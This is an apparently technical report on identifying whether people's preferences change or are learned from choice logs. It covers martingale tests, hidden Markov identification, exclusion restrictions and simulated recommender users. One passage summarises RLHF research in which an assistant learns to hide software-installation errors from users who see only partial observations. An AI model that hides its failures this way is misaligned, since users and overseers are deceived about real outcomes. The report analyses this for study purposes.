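Commitments can help reveal whether a person's taste has changed or she has learned more about a fixed taste. Suppose Ana must choose a two-month subscription to sport for both months, news for both months, or sport followed by news. If she is learning about a fixed taste and now prefers sport, she expects to prefer it next month too, so she never chooses the mixed subscription. If she expects her taste to change, she might choose it. Frick and colleagues prove that, in their model of forward-looking people who don't value variety for its own sake, refusing such mixed commitments is exactly what distinguishes learning from other changes in utility.

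However, many changing tastes never lead to an expected reversal. Suppose Ana always opens the subject she currently prefers, is equally likely to start with either, and makes the same choice as the week before with probability 0.9. Two explanations fit three weeks of choices:

| Week | Her taste gap if her taste changes | Her estimate if she is learning a fixed taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 or −1 | +0.64 or −0.64 |
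| 2 | +1 or −1 | +0.8 or −0.8 |
| 3 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

In the learning explanation, her true gap is fixed at +1 or −1, and she becomes certain of it in week 3. Her estimates satisfy the martingale rule. For example, if her estimate is 0.8, it moves to 1 with probability 0.9 and to −1 with probability 0.1, so the average is still 0.8. Every sequence of choices has the same probability under both explanations. The same construction works for a log of any finite length $T$, with estimates of size $0.8^{T-t}$ in week $t$.

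Measuring the strength of her preference as well as its direction would help. A martingale's expected changes are zero, so the variance of $u_{t+1}$ equals the variance of $u_t$ plus the variance of the change. People's estimates therefore spread out as they learn. If individual ratings keep moving but the overall spread of tastes stays the same, people can't all be learning about fixed tastes in this way. But this test can't distinguish learning from a random walk, which is also a martingale. Data that fit the common assumption that tastes drift as a random walk could therefore also come from people gradually discovering tastes that never change.

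### What recorded outcomes add

If Ana's beliefs are accurate, facts about the world can help show whether her belief or her taste changed. If fact-checkers find that 80% of the app's political stories were reliable in both January and June, her belief did not change, so her taste must have. If reliability fell from 80% to 20%, the change in belief fully explains the change in her choices.

But people's beliefs may be wrong. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, extends the framework of Frick and colleagues to data that include both choices and outcomes. In one of Duraj's examples, an employer hires candidates from two groups who are equally likely to succeed at a task. If the employer hires more from the first group, this may be because of a mistaken belief about their chances or because of a preference for them. Either of these could make a candidate from the first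 group worth 0.2 to the employer and one from the second −0.2:

| Explanation | Group | Believed chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | First | 60% | 1 | −1 |
| | Second | 40% | 1 | −1 |
| Preference | First | 50% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| | Second | 50% | 0.8 | −1.2 |

An analyst who sees that half the candidates in each group succeed knows which beliefs would be correct, but not which beliefs the employer holds. To identify the employer's beliefs, Duraj's method also needs choices from many different menus, such as bets on whether each candidate will succeed, and it assumes state-independent utility. The analyst first uses the choices to find which beliefs could explain them. If the employer's beliefs are accurate, the outcomes that follow each choice must occur as often as those beliefs predict on average. If they don't, the analyst can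 estimate how far the beliefs are from the truth.

This approach can also separate two kinds of learning. In another of Duraj's examples, a student is learning both which careers she would enjoy and which she is likely to get. She eventually learns her tastes, but her beliefs about the job market keep changing. While she is unsure of her tastes, she would value a choice between two guaranteed jobs. Once she knows her tastes, a guarantee of the job she prefers is just as good as having the choice.

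### Preferences that people discover or construct

The companies that want to know people's preferences often also control the experiences from which people discover them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer with fixed tastes $\beta$ who doesn't know them. A provider gives her a bundle $x_t$, and she experiences

$$u_t = \alpha + x_t^\top\beta + \varepsilon_t,$$

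where $\alpha$ is a known baseline and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. She estimates $\beta$ by regressing her past experiences on the bundles.

Suppose sport is really worth 2 to Ana and news 4, but she thinks each is worth 3. If the app always gives her one of each together, she expects 6 and on average gets 6, so she has no reason to correct either mistake. Giving her the two separately would soon reveal both mistakes. Now suppose news is really worth 5. The bundle is better than she expected, but she can't tell which part made it better. If her past experience of each is equally informative, she raises both estimates equally, including the one for sport, which was already too high. Her choices would then suggest that her taste for sport is growing, when only her belief about it has changed.

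Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider can affect how fast a consumer learns, even without knowing her true or estimated tastes. The provider can slow her learning by bundling things she has often consumed together, or speed it up with bundles that break up familiar combinations. They also note that correlated experiences can produce shifting and inconsistent evaluations, which psychologists often take as evidence that people construct preferences on the spot.

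These results complicate the martingale test, because a predictable shift in Ana's choices doesn't rule out learning if the analyst knows more than she does. Ana doesn't expect her estimates to move in any particular direction, but a platform that knows her mistakes can predict how they will move and even steer them.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that AI shopping agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. In their model, a shopper starts with opinions about only a few features of a product. The shopper can state some preferences, such as a maximum price, when asked, but needs examples or a technical explanation before stating others. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and everyone wanted help with at least one. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75%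 after an explanation.

They then tested AI agents on simulated shoppers of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences. When it had to talk to the shopper first, the two ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category.

Each simulated shopper has a fixed ideal item from the start and only becomes aware of more of its features. Saracay and colleagues call this construction, but in this report's terms it is discovery, because the shopper doesn't acquire a new preference. The human study can't show whether real people discover their preferences or make them up, because someone who states a preference after seeing three sweaters could have done either. Showing people the same examples in different random orders would be more informative. If the order still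 affected their preferences after everyone had plenty of varied experience, it would be hard to argue that they were simply discovering a fixed taste.

### Choices made with the future in mind

Beliefs about the future raise a further problem, because people sometimes choose things now for later benefits. Suppose Ana opens a long background article 62% of the time when the alternative is a short news story. In a logit model, this means she values the article 0.5 more than the story. She may enjoy it that much more, or she may enjoy it 0.4 less but expect it to make every story tomorrow more enjoyable, by 1 in total. If she gives tomorrow's enjoyment 0.9 times the weight of today's, the article is still worth $-0.4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.5$ more to her. Her choices tomorrow wouldn't reveal the benefit, because it applies equally to every story.

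Economists describe such choices with the equation

$$v(a,x) = \pi(a,x) + \beta\sum_{x'}P(x' \mid x,a)\,V(x').$$

Here $\pi$ is the immediate payoff from action $a$ in situation $x$, $V(x')$ is the value of being in situation $x'$ next period, and the discount factor $\beta$ is the weight given to the future. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain a result by Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Even if the analyst knows the distribution of the random shocks to choice, they can infer only the differences in $v$ between actions from choices. Without further restrictions, any discount factor between 0 and 1 can fit these differences if payoffs are adjusted to match.

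The standard model assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities $P(x' \mid x,a)$, which the analyst can estimate from what happens after each action. If Ana's beliefs can differ from the truth, they are another unknown. She might think the article has only a 50% chance of bringing tomorrow's benefit but enjoy it 0.05 more than the short story today, and the total would still be 0.5.

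The usual solution is to assume a value for the discount factor and set the payoff of one option to zero in every situation. Setting that payoff to zero is harmless in a model without foresight, because only differences in payoff affect choices. With foresight, the level of a payoff also affects how much a person wants to reach a situation. As Aguirregabiria and colleagues note, a wrong assumption can then reverse the sign of a policy's predicted effect if the policy changes how actions lead to situations. Once the article no longer helped Ana enjoy tomorrow's stories, she would still open it 62% of the time if she had never looked ahead, but only 40% if she had chosen it for that benefit.

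Frick and colleagues criticise common models that represent noise by adding a separate random shock to every action, including waiting. Suppose a student with offers from two PhD programmes can decide before or after visiting them, and deciding later costs nothing. These models predict that the student will decide early more than half the time, because deciding early gives the student an earlier chance to benefit from a favourable shock. When people choose between consuming something now and waiting, the models also estimate a discount factor that is too low if people usually consume now and too high if they usually wait.

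Sometimes we can't even tell whether people look ahead. Turansick proved that planners can be indistinguishable from short-sighted people if their first choices don't depend on later menus. Many datasets have this condition built in, because they record only how often people choose each option from the first menu and how often they make each second choice given the first. They can't show a first choice that varies with the second menu, so they can't reveal planning. To detect planning, the app could tell a random half of its users today that there will be no sports stories tomorrow. If those users read more sport today than the others, they are probably looking ahead.

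### Learning goals from people with mistaken beliefs

About a decade ago, AI researchers began to account for mistaken beliefs when inferring preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred what people wanted while allowing for false beliefs and a tendency to give in to temptation. If someone walks past an open café to a noodle shop that has closed, a method that assumes full knowledge can't explain the trip. Their method could infer that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had closed. However, researchers using it must specify in advance which mistakes people might make.

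In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine studied people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world, such as a novice who misjudges how a spacecraft in a video game responds to the controls. They first estimated the person's mistaken model of the controls from tasks with known goals, which removed one of the two unknowns, much as the paid puzzles did for Ana's planner. They then used that model to infer the person's goal in other tasks and help them achieve it. The method assumes that the person has the same misunderstanding in those tasks.

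Later work applied the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider people who see only part of what the system did. Let $G(s)$ be the true value to the person of a sequence of events $s$, and let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability they give to that sequence after observing $o$. They compare outputs by a logit rule, using the expected value of what they think happened:

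$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to install software and can hide the error messages if it fails. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system 0. When the user sees no error message, they think there is a 90% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so they value what they see at −0.5. Standard RLHF treats this as the value of what really happened. It therefore scores a hidden failure at −0.5 and a visible one at −5, and the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when observations are a fixed function of events and the resulting behaviour isn't truly optimal, the assistant must make its performance look better than it is, sacrifice some real value to make a good impression, or both.

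Correctly modelling the user's beliefs helps, but it may not be enough. In the example, an untouched system worth 1 and a hidden failure worth −14 would also average −0.5, so more comparisons of the same observations could not distinguish these values from the true ones. If we also know that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one, the ambiguity disappears, because comparisons with visible failures then determine the difference in value between a failure and an untouched system. Lang and colleagues show more generally that, depending on the task's structure, the ambiguity can disappear or remain large enough to allow very bad outcomes. In small experiments, taking users' limited view into account improved performance.

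Their analysis assumes that the user's values are fixed and that the system designer knows the user's beliefs. Both assumptions may fail over months of use. If the user comes to suspect that half of all silent logs hide a failure, the value they place on a silent log falls from −0.5 to −2.5. It would fall by the same amount if they still suspected only 10% of silent logs but had come to see a failure as five times as bad. The designer could distinguish these two changes by comparing the user's ratings of visible failures with their ratings of systems they can see are untouched. A change in suspicion alone would leave the gap between those ratings at 5, while the change in values would raise it to 25.

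## Which assumptions make preference transitions recoverable?

An analyst can sometimes recover how preferences change even if choices, menus and preferences all affect one another. *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) proves this for a model with a hidden state $\theta_t$ and an observed record $w_t$. Ana's record would be her menu and her click. This week's state and record can both depend on last week's state and record, so reading about sport may change her taste. The distribution of four consecutive records determines the rule behind these changes if the rule is the same every week. If it varies, the analyst needs five records.

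### How the proof works

Suppose there are two preference states and the menu is always sport ($s$) and news ($n$). Fix what Ana opened last week and this week. The rest of a four-week record then forms a two-by-two table $R(y_t, y_{t-1})$, with next week's click in the rows and the click from two weeks ago in the columns. As a matrix, it splits into three parts:

$$R(y_t,y_{t-1}) = F(y_t)\,D(y_t,y_{t-1})\,G(y_{t-1}).$$

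$F$ contains the probabilities of next week's click for each present state. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains the probability of this week's click in each state, given last week's click. $G$ contains the probability of being in each state, given the two earlier clicks.

Last week's click doesn't appear in $F$, and this week's doesn't appear in $G$. Combining the four possible tables therefore cancels almost everything:

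$$R(s,s)\,R(n,s)^{-1}\big[R(s,n)\,R(n,n)^{-1}\big]^{-1} = F(s)\,K\,F(s)^{-1}.$$

The analyst can calculate the left side from the data. The right side is an eigenvalue decomposition with a diagonal matrix $K$. If the entries of $K$ differ, only one $F(s)$ fits, apart from the order of its columns. The entry for state $i$ is

$$k_i = \frac{P(s\mid s,i)\;P(n\mid n,i)}{P(n\mid s,i)\;P(s\mid n,i)},$$

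where $P(s \mid n,i)$ is the chance that someone now in state $i$ opens sport this week after opening news last week. Once the analyst knows $F$ for two successive weeks, inverting matrices gives the transition rule. A constant rule makes $F$ the same in both weeks, which is why it saves a period.

### What the theorem assumes about users

The Markov assumption is that, given Ana's preference and record last week, nothing older affects what she wants or does now. An interest in football that returns every August violates this assumption, and so does getting bored of sport only after five stories in a row.

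Limited feedback is the assumption that last week's preference affects this week's menu and click only through this week's preference and last week's record. Suppose the app chooses menus partly by how long Ana lingered over each story last week, but doesn't record those times. Her menu then depends directly on last week's preference, and the assumption fails.

Invertibility requires the records to contain enough information about the states. People in different states must go on to behave differently, and earlier records must help predict the present state. The condition fails if a taste is drawn independently at random each week, or if it can take any value on a continuous scale but the record contains only clicks on a few options. The analyst can check part of this condition because the tables $R$ are observable.

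Another assumption is needed to match states across clicks. The proof identifies the states separately for each present click, so the analyst must match those found after a sport click with those found after a news click. Hu and Shum assume a known ordering, for example that people in the sport state are always more likely than others to open sport next week. Sports fans who want a break after every sports story would violate this, and the analyst would swap the two states whenever someone opened sport. For a continuous preference, the assumption also sets the units. In the 2008 working paper version, a state's value can be the median outcome it leads to in the next period, so a "large" change in preference means a large change in later behaviour.

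### When clicks depend only on the present preference

The remaining assumption, that $k_i$ differs between states, is the hardest to satisfy for preferences. Here $k_i$ measures how closely this week's click is linked to last week's among people who now have the same preference. If clicks depend only on the present preference, there is no such link, and $k_i = 1$ in every state. If habit is equally strong in every state, $k_i$ is still the same across states. For example, in a logit model where having just opened sport adds $\beta$ to its appeal, $k_i = e^\beta$ in both states.

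Varying the menu may not help either. If clicks depend only on the present preference and menu, the choice probabilities cancel out of $k_i$, leaving only the rule that generates menus. A recommender that uses only logged menus and clicks applies the same rule whatever Ana now prefers, so $k_i$ is again the same in both states. The condition is more likely to hold if her preference shapes the menu directly, perhaps because sports fans go to the sports section themselves.

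Hu and Shum illustrate this with a well-known model of a depot manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Their conditions hold if the hidden state affects how quickly a bus gains mileage, but fail if it affects only how much the manager wants to keep an engine. The theorem therefore suits hidden road conditions better than hidden tastes. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (Bunting, 2022) makes a related point about permanent types, which the theorem can't recover from differences in choice behaviour alone.

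Failing a theorem's conditions doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, but here it often is. Let $T_y$ be the matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the probability that someone in state $i$ picks $y$ and then moves to state $j$. The probability of a log is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \pi\,T_{y_1}T_{y_2}\cdots T_{y_T}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\pi$ holds the starting probabilities and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Take any invertible matrix $S$ whose rows sum to one, and replace each $T_y$ with $ST_yS^{-1}$ and $\pi$ with $\pi S^{-1}$. Every $S$ cancels, so every log keeps its probability. As long as no entry becomes negative, the result is another valid model. If all the entries of $T_y$ are positive, infinitely many choices of $S$ work.

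The table applies this to the two-state example, using an $S$ with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1).

| | Original model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens sport in state A | 90% | 84% |
| Opens sport in state B | 30% | 30% |
| Stays in A after opening sport | 90% | 97% |
| Stays in A after opening news | 90% | 61% |
| Moves from B to A after either | 10% | 11% |
| Starts in A | 50% | 56% |

In the original model, clicks have no effect on preferences, while in the rival model, opening a news story often ends a taste for sport. Choices from this menu cannot distinguish the two models, no matter how many are logged. Their predictions do differ for an app that has not yet been tried, one that offers only sport for many months and then restores the usual menu. The original model predicts that 60% of users would then open sport. The rival predicts 72%, assuming that a forced click affects people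 in the same way as a free one.

The three-choice theorem of Gassiat and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that clicks don't affect later preferences, which excludes the rival.

Even when the theorem applies, estimates can be imprecise. In a simulation by Hu and Shum with two states and 50,000 cases, the values of $k_i$ were far apart, at 361 and 1.5, but one estimated transition probability still had a standard error of 0.14, compared with less than 0.01 when the states were visible.

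### Knowing the choice model

The rival fits because it changes the choice model. If the analyst knows that people open sport 90% of the time in state A and 30% in state B, the rival is no longer possible. The analyst can also calculate how many people with any given history are in each state. If a share $r$ of them open sport next, the share in state A is $(r-0.3)/0.6$.

Of the people who opened sport in week 1, 72% open it again in week 2, so 70% of them are in state A that week. Among those who do open it again, Bayes' rule raises the share to 87.5%. In week 3, 78% of this group open sport, so 80% are in state A. For people who opened news and then sport, the shares in state A are 42.9% in week 2 and 44.3% in week 3. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances of being in state A in week 3 for people who opened sport in week 2 while in A and in B. Then

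$$0.875a + 0.125b = 0.800, \qquad 0.429a + 0.571b = 0.443,$$

which gives $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. Repeating this for people who opened news in week 2 gives the same two numbers, so the analyst can conclude that clicks don't change preferences.

A known choice model also defines each state by its choice probabilities. Someone in state A would open sport 90% of the time from this menu, but the analyst still needs a reason to think that the state is a taste and not an unrecorded context.

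A small mistake about the choice model can lead to a badly wrong conclusion. An analyst who wrongly assumed that people in state A open sport 84% of the time would recover the rival model, fit every log perfectly and conclude that news stories make people less interested in sport.

Economists usually rely on a known choice model too. According to *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Buchholz, Shum and Xu, 2018), Magnac and Thesmar argued that an analyst who assumes no formula for utility can recover the utility of each option only by fully specifying the distribution of the random shocks. Buchholz and colleagues instead leave that distribution unspecified, but they assume a formula for utility with a few unknown parameters and require an observed variable that varies continuously.

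Bunting shows that a short panel can reveal the whole distribution of permanent tastes if the shocks follow the logit form, utility is linear, the discount factor is known and an observed variable varies continuously. For a news app, that variable might be the length of an advert. Bunting uses the choice model to prove that different mixtures of tastes would produce different choices, which researchers without such a model often just assume. The proof doesn't cover hidden tastes that change.

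### Menus that affect the choice but not the next preference

An exclusion restriction can make the choice model recoverable when the analyst doesn't know it in advance. Suppose everyone chooses between sport and news in weeks 1 and 3. In week 2, the app randomly offers each user either sport and news or sport and weather. The restriction is that, among users who were in the same state in week 2 and opened sport, the menu they were offered has no effect on their next preference.

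Let $a_i(y_1)$ be the probability that someone opens $y_1$ in week 1 and is in state $i$ in week 2. Let $p_i^m$ be the chance that they then open sport from menu $m$, and $c_i(y_3)$ the chance that they open $y_3$ in week 3 after doing so. For people who open sport in week 2,

$$N_m(y_1,y_3) = a_A(y_1)\,p_A^m\,c_A(y_3) + a_B(y_1)\,p_B^m\,c_B(y_3).$$

The restriction adds two equations because it requires $c_A$ and $c_B$ each to be the same for both menus. The two tables $N_m$ contain eight numbers. If the analyst also uses the overall share of sport clicks in week 1, there are eight unknowns with the restriction and ten without it.

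Suppose people in state A open sport 90% of the time from either menu, while people in state B open it 30% of the time against news and 60% against weather. With the transition rule from the original model, the tables are:

| Weeks 1 and 3 | Opened sport over news in week 2 | Opened sport over weather in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, sport | 0.3370 | 0.3564 |
| Sport, news | 0.0950 | 0.1296 |
| News, sport | 0.0950 | 0.1296 |
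| News, news | 0.0730 | 0.1344 |

As in the three-click example, we can cancel one state by subtracting $z$ times the last column from the middle one. Here $z$ is the ratio of that state's two chances of opening sport, and it must satisfy

$$z^2 - 1.5z + 0.5 = 0,$$

so $z$ is 1 or 0.5. With $z = 0.5$, state B cancels, and the numbers that remain show that people in state A who open sport in week 2 open it again in week 3 with probability 0.84. With $z=1$, state A cancels, and the corresponding figure for state B is 0.36.

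The remaining numbers also show how much each state contributes to the middle column. Among people who opened sport in week 1, state A contributes 0.378 and state B 0.054. Among those who opened news, they contribute 0.072 and 0.096. Dividing each contribution by the chance of opening sport in week 2 must give the overall shares for week 1, 60% sport and 40% news:

$$\frac{0.378}{p_A} + \frac{0.054}{p_B} = 0.6, \qquad \frac{0.072}{p_A} + \frac{0.096}{p_B} = 0.4.$$

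So $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.3$. Someone who stays in A with probability $q$ opens sport in week 3 with probability $0.9q + 0.3(1-q)$. Setting this equal to 0.84 gives $q = 0.9$. For people in state B, the same calculation with 0.36 gives a 10% chance of moving to A. The analyst has recovered the choice model and how preferences change after a sport click, without assuming that clicks have no effect on them.

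Changing the menu must affect choices differently in the two states. If replacing news with weather multiplied the chance of opening sport by the same amount in both states, the equation would have a single solution and the states would be indistinguishable.

If the menu can also change the preference, the rival model fits the experiment exactly. In its state A, people open sport 84% of the time against news and 87% against weather. After opening sport, they stay in A 97% of the time if the alternative was news and 94% if it was weather. If this model were true, an analyst who wrongly imposed the exclusion restriction would conclude that clicks don't affect preferences, and could not detect the mistake from the data. Assigning menus by coin toss makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but the menus can still change their preferences.

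### Variables that affect the preference but not the choice

The reverse restriction uses a variable that affects preferences but has no separate effect on choices. Suppose an app gives a random half of its users free tickets to a match, and a reliable survey shows that this raises the share in state A from 50% to 70%. If the share who open sport rises from 60% to 72%, the chances of opening sport in the two states must satisfy

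$$0.5p_A + 0.5p_B = 0.6, \qquad 0.7p_A + 0.3p_B = 0.72,$$

so $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.3$. *Identification and estimation of multinomial choice models with latent special covariates* generalises this idea. The 2018 paper proves that if the hidden variable's distribution is known and belongs to a suitable family, the analyst can proceed almost as if the variable were visible. Without the survey, the rise in clicks alone could not reveal the two chances. The restriction would also fail if the tickets made people notice sports stories more without making them like sport more.

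Past choices can sometimes serve as an excluded variable. Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, studies people who choose both whether to work and how much to consume. If changing jobs or stopping work is costly, last year's work affects this year's. The restriction is that last year's work has no further effect on consumption once we account for a person's type, circumstances and present work. For Ana, the equivalent would be that the section she read last week affects which section she opens today, but not how long she reads once she has opened it. This fails if reading about sport increases her taste for it, so the restriction rules out much of what a study of changing preferences is meant to measure.

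### Random menus and repeated probes

Random menus reveal the effects of the menus people saw even without an exclusion restriction, as with the sport-heavy page. *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* (2023) examines the harder case in which an observed variable responds to past choices, as ordinary menus do. It gives conditions under which several parameter values still fit the complete distribution of the data.

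Another approach is to ask the same questions at intervals, such as which of two fixed headlines a user would rather read. With two states and three yes-or-no questions in one session, there are seven unknowns: the share of people in state A and the chance of a "yes" to each question in each state. The frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns give seven independent equations. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses, Polytomous Attributes* (2025) proves more generally that if the questions split into three groups, each informative enough to separate all the states, answers from a single session determine how common each state is, up to relabelling.

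This is the same three-way table with three probes in place of three weeks, so it needs no assumption about how preferences change between sessions. If the probes mean the same thing in January and June, the analyst can match the states and calculate how many people moved between them. Using several probes also gives more information about an individual's state. If half the population is in state A, and people answer "sport" to each probe 90% of the time in A and 30% in B, one "sport" answer raises the chance that Ana is in A to 75%, and three raise it to 96%.

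Given the hidden state, the answers must be independent of one another. People who remember their last answer and try to be consistent with it violate this assumption. Someone who knows that an AI assistant will adapt to their answers may also answer strategically, and a question about politics may itself make someone more interested in politics.

If preferences change slowly, ordinary clicks can serve as probes. If Ana's preferences change only between months, her four weekly clicks within a month all come from one state, and three sport clicks out of four give a 79% probability that she is in state A. But if she actually keeps her state from one week to the next with probability 0.9, more than a quarter of four-week blocks contain a change.

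### Different people, different rules

The analyst usually has to pool many people's logs, and those people may not share a transition rule. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) allows each person to belong to one of a few permanent types. Three periods can be enough if past choices don't directly affect later ones, an observed variable such as the menu takes at least as many values as there are types, and the types respond to it differently. As the 2006 working paper version explains, each sequence of menus adds its own equations, so their number grows quickly.

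With choice dependence, their method requires six periods. The analyst selects people who made the same choice, such as opening sport, in weeks 1, 3 and 5. If only the last choice matters, these people's clicks in weeks 2, 4 and 6 are independent within each type, and the analyst can split the three-way table as before.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, point out a gap in this argument. It recovers the types separately for people whose clicks in weeks 1, 3 and 5 were sport and for those whose clicks were news, but doesn't show which type in one group matches which in the other. One of their simulations, recast in terms of news clicks, shows why this matters:

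| | Sport after sport | Sport after news |
|---|---|---|
| First type | 20% | 70% |
| Second type | 80% | 30% |

The first type tends to alternate and the second tends to repeat its last choice. If we mistakenly pair each type's behaviour after sport with the other's behaviour after news, one type appears to open sport 20% of the time after sport and 30% after news, while the other appears to open it 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. They then look like news fans and sports fans whose last choice hardly affects their next one, when both types respond strongly to it.

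Higgins and Jochmans solve this by matching the types through sequences that move between sport and news. Four periods are enough if each type's next choice depends only on its last one and the types behave differently enough. If the last $p$ choices matter, the method needs $3+p$ periods. With two options and a memory of one choice, four periods can separate at most two types, and eight periods at most eight. Memory must be limited, because a habit that depends on enough past choices can reproduce any set of short sequences.

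*Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) extends these methods to measure a policy's effects on each type. If there are three possible outcomes and each depends on the past only through the previous period's outcome, the method can identify three types from four periods, two of them before the policy. A platform could use this design to measure how a new recommender affected users who repeat their choices and users who alternate. But it applies to a change that has already happened, and it recovers the rules governing choices rather than those governing a changing hidden preference.

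### The assumptions compared

Most rows in the table make their target recoverable only in combination with others.

| Assumption | What it rules out | What it helps recover | Can choices test it? | How it may fail for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | Direct effects of older events | Transition rule | They can reject a given limit, but a longer memory may fit | Interests return each season, or an assistant brings up old conversations |
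| Limited feedback | Direct effects of the last preference on the present record | Transition rule | Not on its own | The system uses signals it doesn't log |
| Invertibility | States that later behaviour can't separate | Mix of states, transition rule | In part | There are too few options, or users accept whatever the assistant suggests |
| Distinct responses | The same $k_i$ in different states | Transition rule | Yes, if the other assumptions hold | Clicks depend only on the present preference |
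| Known ordering | States that swap places after some choices | Matching of states over time | No | Fans want a break from their favourite subject |
| Known choice model | Other links between preference and choice | Present state, transition rule | In part | Attention changes, or users start to accept defaults |
| Menu doesn't affect next preference | Persuasion by unchosen options | Choice model, transition rule | In part, with three or more menus | Seeing an option makes people like it |
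| Preference shifter doesn't affect choice | Direct effects on attention or convenience | Choice model | Not on its own | A campaign also makes the subject more noticeable |
| Random menus | Menus chosen to suit hidden tastes | Effects of the menus tried | Yes, by comparing earlier choices | Other parts of the app override the coin toss |
| Repeated probes | Answers that affect one another or change meaning | Present state, movement between sessions | In part, with extra probes | Users remember answers or try to steer the system |
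| Shared transition rule | Lasting differences in how people change | Population's transition rule | Yes, with long logs | Heavy users respond differently from light users |
| Slow change | Moods and quick reversals | Approximate trajectory | In part | Preferences shift within a conversation |
| Permanent types | Movement between types | Each type's rule for choices | In part, with long logs | The system turns one type into another |

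### Predicting the effects of an untried system

Hu and Shum's theorem recovers a rule that includes the behaviour of the old recommender. To predict what a new one would do, the analyst has to separate the rule into three parts:

$$\underbrace{P(y_t \mid M_t,\theta_t)}_{\text{choice model}}\;\;\underbrace{P(M_t \mid y_{t-1},M_{t-1},\theta_t)}_{\text{how menus arise}}\;\;\underbrace{P(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1},y_{t-1},M_{t-1})}_{\text{transition rule}}.$$

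A new recommender changes the middle part, so the analyst replaces that part and keeps the other two. This is valid only if people shown the same menus under the new system would make choices in the same way and their preferences would change in the same way.

Some assumptions have to hold only in the old data. Random menus, limited feedback, invertibility, distinct responses and accurate probes help the analyst recover the transition rule, but the new system doesn't have to satisfy them. For example, a recommender that never randomises can still use a rule learned from random menus.

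Other assumptions must also hold under the new system. The choice model has to apply to the new menus, the limit on memory has to hold for longer runs of similar stories, and new users must follow the same rule as the old ones. If the analyst assumed that the old menus didn't affect preferences directly, the same must be true of the new ones. An experiment that swapped news for weather might support this assumption for ordinary front pages, but not for an assistant that spends an hour arguing for one option. The old logs also have to include each kind of menu for people in each state, or the analyst needs a formula to fill the gaps.

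People who plan ahead are a further difficulty, because the way they choose depends on what they expect the system to do. Suppose Ana opens sport partly because she knows the app will then show her more of it. If a new app ignored her clicks, she would open sport less often, even with the same taste and the same menu. To predict this, the analyst must recover how much she values each story as well as how often she opens it. Hu and Shum show how to recover these values once the transition rule is known, using the usual assumptions about the discount factor, one option's payoff and the random shocks. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption about the shocks can affect predictions for a new policy.

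## How well do fitted models recover preferences when the truth is known?

A log of real choices doesn't record the true preference, so nobody can check a model's estimate of Ana's taste against her actual taste. Researchers therefore simulate users with a program that sets each user's preference state at every step. They give the model only the menus and choices, then compare its estimates with the preferences set by the program.

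How well a fitted model recovers preferences depends on how much it has in common with the simulator. Suppose the simulated users follow the two-state example, and the analyst fits a two-state hidden Markov model to runs of three clicks. With enough users, the estimates will be close to the truth. Now suppose the simulated users have no hidden preferences, only the two-click habit that produces the same runs of three clicks. The analyst would get the same estimates, even though the simulator has no preference states. An analyst who ran only the first test would not discover this failure.

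### An early test on simulated recommender users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a simulation to test their method for predicting how a new recommender would change its users. The simulation let them see how simulated users responded to recommenders that nobody had deployed.

In the simulation, every preference and every item is a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite direction. Users start with preferences around 130°. They choose by the logit rule, weighted by each item's share of the slate, but their sensitivity to value depends on where their preference is on the circle. This sensitivity has one peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. A recommender can therefore gain engagement by moving users' preferences to 270°, where users more reliably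 choose what they like.

The transition rule adapts Bernheim and colleagues' economic theory of chosen preferences. Under the rule, users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the present one, and they tend to adopt preferences that those slates would satisfy.

The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step trajectories, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. A neural network took each user's past slates and clicks as input and produced a probability distribution over their next preference. The assumed choice model, which matched the simulator's, converted this distribution into a prediction of the next click, and the network was trained to improve those predictions. The training data didn't include the users' preferences, and the network had to learn the transition rule.

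Carroll and colleagues compared the network with exact inference by an analyst who knows the transition rule, which is the best any method could do. The network predicted preferences about as well. It was also good at predicting how preferences would evolve under a recommender that shows a representative mix of all content, though this test was fairly easy because about 40% of the slates in the data already showed such a mix.

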